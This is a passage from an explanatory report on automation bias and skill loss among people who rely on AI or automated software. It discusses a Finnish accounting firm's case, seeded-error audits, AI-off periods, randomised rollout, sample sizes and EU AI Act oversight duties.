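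The researchers chose this firm for closer study because it had already lost the skill. The case is good evidence that such a loss can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. The researchers also showed their model to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised the problem and found the model useful. Their agreement makes the model more plausible but cannot establish that each arrow in it is correct.

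Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could not determine when the accountants lost their skill. They expected the process to have several stages but did not observe any. The interviews are consistent with either a gradual decline from 2008 onwards or a sharp fall in the first two years, so the case does not show whether the decline was staged or driven by continuous feedback.

The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. An AI system that makes visible mistakes might keep its users more alert than this software did. One that is nearly as reliable as the software could erode its users' skills in the same way, and they might find it harder to work out how it reached its results.

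### What happens to other people who lose their AI

Organisations rarely let researchers study failures like this one, and the newer evidence on losing access to AI mostly concerns individuals. Riva and colleagues note that most of the studies they reviewed measured people's performance over minutes to weeks, and that effects on organisations are largely inferred.

The results vary. In experiments with 1,222 people, those who lost an AI assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had one. The drop was especially large among people who had asked the AI for answers instead of hints. Frustration may partly explain it, since ten minutes is hardly long enough to lose a skill. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no evidence that using AI harmed people's performance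 once they no longer had it. Participants with less education did modestly better on the follow-up questions if they had used AI for the task, though this was also a short-term result.

A workplace study that Riva and colleagues cite is also encouraging. Among 5,172 customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and the agents kept part of this gain during outages. The assistant had been trained on text from the best agents, so the others could learn from its suggestions. The fixed-asset software also offered explanations, but its users could finish the job without reading them.

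In a smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models, six of them students, to go without the models for four working days. All ten said that using the models had impeded their skills. They also postponed tasks, accepted lower standards and misjudged how long work would take. Oh and colleagues interpret these difficulties as a sign that people had adapted how they worked to the technology, rather than as evidence of declining skills. The study also shows that a short outage is a poor test of lost skill, because people can put off the tasks they cannot do. The accountants lost their software permanently, so they could not postpone their clients' tax reports until it came back.

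### Whether the skill was worth keeping

Arguably, the firm should have kept the software and let the skill go. People give up skills when better tools make them unnecessary, and maintaining every old skill would take time that staff could spend learning something useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues acknowledged in their first report that keeping this skill was of unclear value if accounting was going to become more automated anyway. The accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial.

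Suppose keeping a skill through practice takes 24 working days a year, and losing the software without the skill would require 300 working days of corrections and retraining. If practice would prevent all of that work, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of losing the software is above 24/300, or 8 per cent. A firm that expects to keep its software for decades might sensibly decide not to practise.

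This firm's own managers chose when to withdraw the software, so if they had known that the skill was gone, they could have retrained the accountants first and used the old software to check their work. Much of the disruption therefore came from the managers' false belief about what their staff could do. They would not have had the same chance to prepare if the software had failed suddenly or its vendor had gone out of business.

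The researchers' main answer to the objection is that these accountants were still legally responsible for reports they did not fully understand. Losing an obsolete skill is harmless, but someone who is accountable for a report should be able to tell whether it is right. Serious misconduct in tax reporting can bring a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

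This is a good argument against leaving responsibility with people who lack the skill, but it does not by itself show that they must relearn it. A firm could instead pay the vendor to take responsibility, if the law and the vendor allowed it. But someone would still have to be able to check whether the software applied the tax rules correctly, and the firm would depend even more on the vendor.

Penttinen gives Athow another reason for keeping some routine work. He thinks people need to work with the details to have good insights, whereas advocates of automation want accountants to spend less time entering figures and more time interpreting them. His colleague Joona Ruissalo suggests workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, and audits in which staff have to justify the system's outputs. Such audits would have given this firm's managers a chance to discover the problem before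 2015.

### Recovery and the idea of lock-in

The recovery counts against the idea that years of dependence make a loss of skill irreversible. After about seven years with the software, the accountants were visibly regaining their skill within roughly two years. Longterm Wiki places Lock-in after ten years, so this case is a direct test of it only if the first report's longer estimate of the software's use is correct. The researchers also did not measure whether the accountants returned to their earlier level.

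The firm also had a lot of help from the vendor's experts, outside courses, and Sue, an accountant who had done the work manually at the firm before the software arrived. If most firms had adopted the same software and stopped training people, there might have been no courses and few experts to hire. A single firm can recover a skill fairly easily while people elsewhere still have it, but a whole profession that had lost it would find it much harder.

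The accountants could also learn from the software, because its calculations followed explicit rules that they could reconstruct in a spreadsheet. A firm that lost a machine learning system might have only the system's past outputs to study, with no rules that an accountant could follow by hand.

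## How a study could tell the accounts apart

Managers at the Finnish firm learned what their accountants could do without the software only after withdrawing it. A firm can't use its override log, the record of how often staff reject or change the system's recommendations, to tell the five accounts apart or even to see whether checking has got worse. But a firm that wants to learn sooner what its staff can do unaided will probably look there first.

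### What an override log leaves out

The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

*e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that people catch, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that they reject. Suppose the software in the accounts office is wrong on 10 per cent of invoices, and the clerks catch 70 per cent of these errors and reject 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. They then override 11.5 per cent of all recommendations. Two years later, the logged override rate is 4.7 per cent. The table gives two possible reasons for the fall.

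| | At the start | Later: better software | Later: laxer clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Error detection rate (*d*) | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Correct outputs rejected (*f*) | 5% | 2% | 1.36% |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all invoices | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.5% |

The log looks the same whether the software has improved or the clerks have become laxer. But the office misses less than half as many errors as before in the first case, and more than twice as many in the second.

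Checking which overrides were right would not solve the problem. Per 1,000 invoices, the firm would find 28 correct overrides with the better software and 35 with the laxer clerks. But 28 correct overrides could mean that the clerks caught 70 per cent of 40 errors or 28 per cent of 100. To find out which, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the invoices that the clerks accepted. This gets more expensive as the software improves and errors become rarer. At an error rate of 4 per cent, an auditor would have to check about 4,000 invoices to find 160 errors.

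The remaining errors may also get harder to spot. If a new version of the software removes the obvious mistakes, clerks will catch a smaller share of errors even if they check as carefully as before.

### Seeded errors

If researchers seed the errors themselves, they know which outputs are wrong and can keep the errors equally hard to spot over time. Airports have used a similar method for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the American aviation regulator introduced threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns and other dangerous items to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether security staff notice them. Officials hoped it would also make the staff more diligent.

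*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3 per cent of bags contained a projected threat. The study also used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests, so the scores did reflect how well they detected real items. But screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items and a larger share of the projected threats. Seeded errors can therefore show whether detection has changed, but the score may exaggerate how many real errors people catch.

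One reason may be that some of the images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged 34 per cent to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent when the system had projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray, and 8 per cent when it had projected it onto a bag. An accounts office could avoid much of this problem by reusing real past errors with new dates and amounts.

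Detection at Buser's airport improved over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. In a study of automation bias, familiarity with the seeds could hide a decline in checking. Researchers should therefore use new seeds in each period, drawn at random from one large collection so that their average difficulty stays the same. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend a large and representative collection. Researchers should also include outputs they know are correct, to measure how often people reject good advice.

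The airport results are a precedent for the method but not evidence about automation bias. The X-ray machines did not detect explosives automatically, so the study measured how well people searched, not how they responded to wrong advice. A planted test case for automation bias needs a wrong recommendation and contrary evidence that the person can check. In the accounts office, that could be an inflated invoice that the software recommends paying, with the true amount on the purchase order. Duplicate bills that the software fails to flag would test for errors of omission.

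Seeding errors can also make people more careful. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports project threats onto X-ray images partly to counteract this. Ten seeds among the 3,000 invoices a clerk checks in three months add little to the number of errors if the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but increase it by two thirds if the software is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time. Airport screeners also learn immediately whether they have found a projected threat, which frequently reminds them to pay attention. A study of ordinary decline should withhold this feedback until it is over, and give some teams far fewer seeds to measure the effect of the seeding itself.

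No seeded error should be able to hurt anyone. In the accounts office, the software would have to stop a seeded payment before any money left the bank. It would be hard to justify deliberately giving a doctor wrong advice about a current patient, so hospitals would need to use recorded cases. However, doctors may behave differently when they know a case is old. Staff should know that the study includes seeded errors, but not which cases contain them. Managers should see only team averages, because if they could see individual results, staff would have a strong incentive to hunt for seeded errors at the expense of their other work.

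Stopping payment on a bill with a planted error can make it harder to test whether clerks have changed how they check for errors. Suppose a clerk now finds errors by comparing bills with deliveries at the end of the month. If the planted error disappears from her records when she approves the bill, the study will count it as missed, although she might have caught it later. The error therefore has to stay in her records until she makes the monthly comparison.

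Seeded errors also require an agreed right answer. A duplicate invoice therefore makes a much better seed than an unfair selection of job candidates, because people can disagree about what is fair. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its developer treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of another's. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent, which fails the developer's test. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and a court could apply a different standard from both.

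### Recording judgements before the advice appears

A clerk who agrees with the software may have reached the same conclusion on her own. To find out, researchers can ask for her decision first, then show her the recommendation and let her revise it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 of the 22 experiments used this kind of sequence and four showed the advice from the start; some experiments did both.

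Suppose a clerk accepts 95 out of 100 recommendations, but her first answer matched 90 of them. She switched to the software's answer in five of the ten cases where hers differed. If her first answer was right in three of those five, following the software made three correct answers wrong. Repeating this measurement would show whether she switches more often as she gains experience and whether switching makes her decisions more accurate.

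First judgements bring back some of the work that the AI was supposed to save. If each takes ten minutes, asking for one on 5 per cent of 1,000 invoices a month adds more than eight hours of work. First judgements could also change the result. Thinking about an invoice first may help a clerk notice an error and keep her in practice, but committing to an answer may make her more reluctant to change it. Or she may answer carelessly because she knows she can revise it. Researchers can limit these effects by choosing a small share of cases at random and sometimes making the first answer final. In medicine, they should leave out cases where waiting for a second decision could harm the patient.

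### Working with the AI switched off

Planned AI-off periods measure unaided performance directly. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose repeating such tests and calculating

drift = (later unaided performance − earlier unaided performance) / (time between the tests).

If clerks handle 92% of invoices correctly before the software arrives and 86% two years later, the drift is −3 percentage points a year. Harder invoices or lower effort could produce the same drift, so Di Santi and Florida go too far in treating negative drift as a sign that people have handed over their reasoning to the AI. Giving staff recorded cases and paying them for accuracy would help separate lost skill from lower effort, as it would have in the Polish study.

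Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation, but their results suggest why measuring unaided performance is not enough. Even when they removed all loss of skill from the model, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. This changed only when they added a term that let the person's skill contribute to the joint result. A clerk could therefore keep all her skill and still add nothing to the software's decisions. Researchers need to compare the clerk alone, the software alone and the two together.

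AI-off periods slow work. If each of ten clerks handles 50 invoices a day with the software and 20 without it, one AI-off day leaves 300 invoices for later. In a hospital, patients may lose a benefit, so recorded cases are again preferable if the AI is known to improve care. Staff who know the date in advance may put off difficult work, as the language model users did during their four days without access. Assigning cases at random on the day would prevent this.

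Testing clerks on days without the AI could give them practice that protects the skill researchers are trying to measure. A study can check for this by giving some clerks an AI-off day every month and others only at the beginning and end. If the monthly group does better on the final AI-off day, the practice probably helped.

### Asking about trust

Asking users how much they trust the software takes little effort and can help explain why their checking changed. A clerk might check less because she thinks the software is better, or because her queue has got longer. It is most useful to ask for a number, such as how many of the next 100 recommendations she expects to be right, because researchers can compare her answer with the software's true accuracy. They should ask separately about familiar and unusual invoices, since an experienced user may trust the software with one kind and not the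 other.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 20 of the 22 experiments it covered used subjective measures alongside behavioural ones. Because trust and reliance can diverge, questions about trust can only supplement the other measures. They can also remind people that the software makes mistakes. Asking a different quarter of the staff each month would reduce this effect, and each person would still answer three times a year. The answers should be confidential, because staff may not want to tell the managers who bought the software that it is bad.

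### Why start dates should be random

A study needs a baseline from before launch. The researchers would measure staff's unaided performance and working speed. They would also run the software without showing anyone its advice, to learn its error rate. They should start measuring reliance in the first session, before users have had time to become less careful about checking the advice.

A baseline isn't enough if everyone starts on the same day. Suppose all the clerks start in January 2027 and catch fewer errors a year later. By then they have all gained a year of experience, but they have also received the same software updates and faced the same changes in suppliers and workload. Their results could not separate these causes.

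Different start dates help, but only if the clerks don't choose them. The date, the start date and tenure are tied together:

date = start date + tenure.

Suppose each has a steady effect on the error detection rate, with *a* for the effect of the date, *b* for tenure and *c* for the start date:

detection = *a* × date + *b* × tenure + *c* × start date.

Replacing the date with start date plus tenure gives

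detection = (*a* + *c*) × start date + (*a* + *b*) × tenure.

Researchers can therefore estimate only two sums of the three effects, not each effect separately. Suppose clerks who start a month later catch a share of errors 0.5 percentage points higher at the same tenure, and every clerk's share falls by 0.5 points with each month of use. Updates may be raising the share by 0.5 points a month while experience lowers it by 1 point. Or updates may have no effect, experience may lower the share by 0.5 points a month, and more careful people may have chosen to start later.

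Randomising the start dates rules out the second explanation, because careful people are then equally likely to start early or late. With *c* at zero, researchers can work out the effects of date and tenure. The simplest comparison is between people using the same version on the same day. If clerks with 12 months of experience catch 58 per cent of seeded errors and clerks with six months catch 64 per cent, the extra six months probably account for the difference. Clerks who have not started yet, a group the Polish study lacked, show how performance changes without the AI.

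Even with random start dates, late starters may already have heard what their colleagues think of the software, so it is better to randomise whole offices than people who share a room. Late starters also begin with a newer version. If the first version made embarrassing mistakes, early starters may distrust the software long after the developer has fixed them, so the start date would still affect trust. Giving some offices each update a few months late would help to test this, but those offices would have to use inferior software in the meantime.

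Many firms already introduce software in stages, so drawing lots for the order would add little cost. It is also a fair way to decide who waits, unless the firm has good evidence that waiting would harm someone.

### People who leave and averages that mislead

People who stop using the system or leave the organisation can distort the results. Suppose a fifth of the clerks leave between two measurements, and those who remain catch 60 per cent of the seeded errors. The figure for the original group would be 48 per cent if the missing clerks would have caught none, and 68 per cent if they would have caught all. This range is wider than many of the changes researchers would be looking for.

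Researchers should follow the same people over time and keep testing those who stop using the AI but still work at the organisation. They should also compare the last scores of people who left with those of people who stayed. To capture any expertise lost through turnover, they should report the average score of all current staff, including new hires.

Averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose each of 100 clerks catches 70 per cent of errors until one day her detection rate drops to 30 per cent and stays there. If this happens to five clerks each month, the average falls by 2 percentage points a month for 20 months. The graph is a straight line, which looks like continuous feedback, although every clerk changed abruptly. The same could happen with an average across offices that each reach a threshold in a different year.

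Tracking individuals solves this only if there are enough observations of each person. A clerk whose underlying detection rate stays at 70 per cent could easily catch eight of ten seeded errors in one quarter and five of ten in the next by chance. The verification rate is more useful for detecting sudden changes, because the office can record for every invoice whether she opened the purchase order. With 1,000 invoices a month and a true rate of 40 per cent, chance usually moves the monthly figure by only a percentage point or two. But opening a document doesn't prove that she read it, so a sudden fall in this measure still needs support from the seeded errors.

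### Taking the system away again

The claim that dependence becomes hard to reverse needs its own test. After two years, researchers could withdraw the AI from some randomly chosen offices for three months and measure unaided performance every week. If performance returns to its old level within days, lower effort probably caused the decline. A slow recovery would suggest that people had lost a skill and were relearning it. No recovery within three months would support staged decline, although a longer test might still find one.

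When the AI returns, the researchers can see whether staff check it as much as they did when it was new or immediately resume the habits they developed later. Relearning a task does not necessarily make people more suspicious of the software.

The Finnish firm's experience shows that withdrawing the AI can be risky. To reduce this risk, the AI could keep running in the background, and a second clerk could check each case where its answer differed from the first clerk's before any payment went out. How much effort staff make may also depend on whether they expect the AI to return, as it may have for the Polish and Norwegian doctors. Researchers should tell staff honestly how long the withdrawal will last, and compare short withdrawals with permanent ones where an organisation is retiring a system anyway.

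A second test would leave the AI on but make it less reliable by raising the rate of seeded errors from one in 300 invoices to one in 30 for several weeks. Researchers could tell half of the offices about the increase. If clerks have been adjusting rationally, those who know should check more at once, and the others should follow as they find more errors. Under the continuous feedback account, the clerks who don't know may hardly react, because they check too little to notice. If the clerks who know open more purchase orders but still don't catch a larger share of the errors, they may have lost the skill to check.

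### How many seeded errors a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the error detection rate from 70 to 55 per cent between two periods. They accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real fall of this size. The number of seeded errors they need in each period is about

7.85 × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160.

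This treats every response as independent, but some reviewers are consistently better than others. If each reviewer gets ten seeded errors and the correlation between responses from the same reviewer is 0.05, the number has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45.

The study needs about 230 seeded errors per period, and therefore 23 or 24 reviewers. This calculation assumes different reviewers in each period. If the same people take part in both, lasting differences between them cancel out and fewer may be enough. If researchers assign start dates to whole offices, they will need more reviewers, because people who work together tend to develop similar habits.

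A correlation of 0.05 seems reasonably cautious given the airport data. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. With those figures, the formula they used to relate reliability to the number of images gives a correlation of only about 0.02. Clerks may differ from each other more than screeners, who all have to pass the same certification.

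Ten seeded errors are far too few to judge one person by. With the airport's correlation, a score based on ten would have a reliability of about 0.19, and Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the person. Screeners also became harder to tell apart as more of them came close to a perfect score, so reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last. A study should therefore avoid seeded errors that nearly everyone catches.

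Smaller declines are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 70 to 65 per cent would require about 1,370 seeded errors per period, or nearly 2,000 if each reviewer received ten and the correlation was again 0.05. Few organisations have the roughly 200 reviewers this would take, all working on the same kind of output, so several would have to run the study together. Researchers who find no significant change in a small study should not claim that there was none.

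### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts as tenure increases, unless the row describes a particular test.

| Measure | Staged decline | Continuous feedback | Rational adjustment | Fading influence | Change of oversight method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | Falls in steps | Falls gradually | Falls as far as costs and accuracy justify | Falls because people ignore the advice | Old checks fall, new checks rise |
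| Override rate | Falls in steps | Falls gradually | Falls if people stop rejecting good advice | Rises where habits conflict with the advice | Could rise or fall |
| Detection of seeded errors | Falls in steps | Falls gradually | Falls only where checking is not worth its cost | Moves towards the unaided level | Holds steady or improves, if later checks count |
| Giving way to wrong advice after a correct first judgement | Rises in steps | Rises gradually | Rises only if the AI's record justifies it | Falls | Falls for familiar kinds of error |
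| Unaided performance | Falls, then becomes hard to restore | Falls gradually if practice declines | May fall if practice is not worth its cost | Holds steady | Holds steady for skills still in use |
| Trust | Stays too high | Rises above true accuracy | Approaches true accuracy | Falls, or stops affecting decisions | Varies with the kind of case |
| Response to news of more AI errors | More checks, but few extra errors caught | More checks, then another decline | Prompt and lasting increase in checks | Little change | Checks move to the new weak points |
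| Performance after withdrawal | Little or slow recovery | Gradual recovery | Recovery if it is worth the effort | Little change | Depends on which skills people kept using |

No single row of the table is enough to identify an account. Fading influence is the easiest to recognise because it predicts that people will defer to the advice less often over time. Continuous feedback and rational adjustment both predict less checking while the AI works well, so a study can tell them apart only if the AI's reliability changes. Staged decline differs most clearly from continuous feedback in its predictions about sudden changes and about what happens after the AI is withdrawn.

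Some of the accounts could explain almost any result after the event. If checking fell sharply, a supporter of rational adjustment could claim that checks must have taken more time and effort than anyone thought. Researchers should therefore estimate the burden of checking and the harm from errors before the study, and state how much checking those estimates would justify. Supporters of staged decline should also say in advance what would count as a threshold and how long a failure to recover would have to last to support their account.

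The accounts can also be true of different people in the same office. If one clerk finds a better method while another stops paying attention, their average detection rate may not change. Researchers should look for such groups, but check whether they also appear in new data, because dividing a small sample in enough ways will produce a pattern by chance.

### What the EU AI Act could contribute

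The European Union's AI Act could eventually provide some of the data. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or determines access to credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Software that only checks supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This division is awkward because the provider designs the screen but the deployer controls the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that where deployers control the causes of the bias, they should also have to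 make staff aware of it. They also warn that the rule could encourage providers to design systems that people override too often.

The Act does not require anyone to measure the bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision would rarely prove it. They suggest that experts could examine records of many decisions, including time stamps that might reveal a lack of attention. If a recruiter used to spend four minutes on each application and now spends 20 seconds, that would be a reason to investigate. But she might also have become more efficient, so time stamps can't replace seeded errors.

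According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must keep for at least six months the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that they control them. A study comparing a recruiter's third year with her first would need logs kept for longer. The logs also need not show what she looked at outside the system, or what she would have decided without it. Employers that use such a system must notify affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That notification would be a natural time to discuss seeded errors and who may see the results.

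The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that these dates cover deployers as well as providers.

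Many of the systems that people have used longest may stay outside these rules for some time. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment system without the logging duty, although its staff might be the most dependent on AI.

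Providers of high-risk systems also have to plan how to monitor them after sale. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these plans no longer have to follow a European Commission template. That saves work but may make monitoring results harder to compare between systems.

The deadline could distort a study's results. If many employers retrain their staff in December 2027, checking may increase that month among people at every level of experience. Random start dates would help separate this increase from the effect of tenure. The Act does not require employers to measure how well their staff work without a system, but those that introduce one after the deadline still have time to do so. If one of these employers starts on 2 December 2027 and keeps its logs for longer than the minimum, researchers could compare its staff's first and third years with the system by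 the end of 2030.
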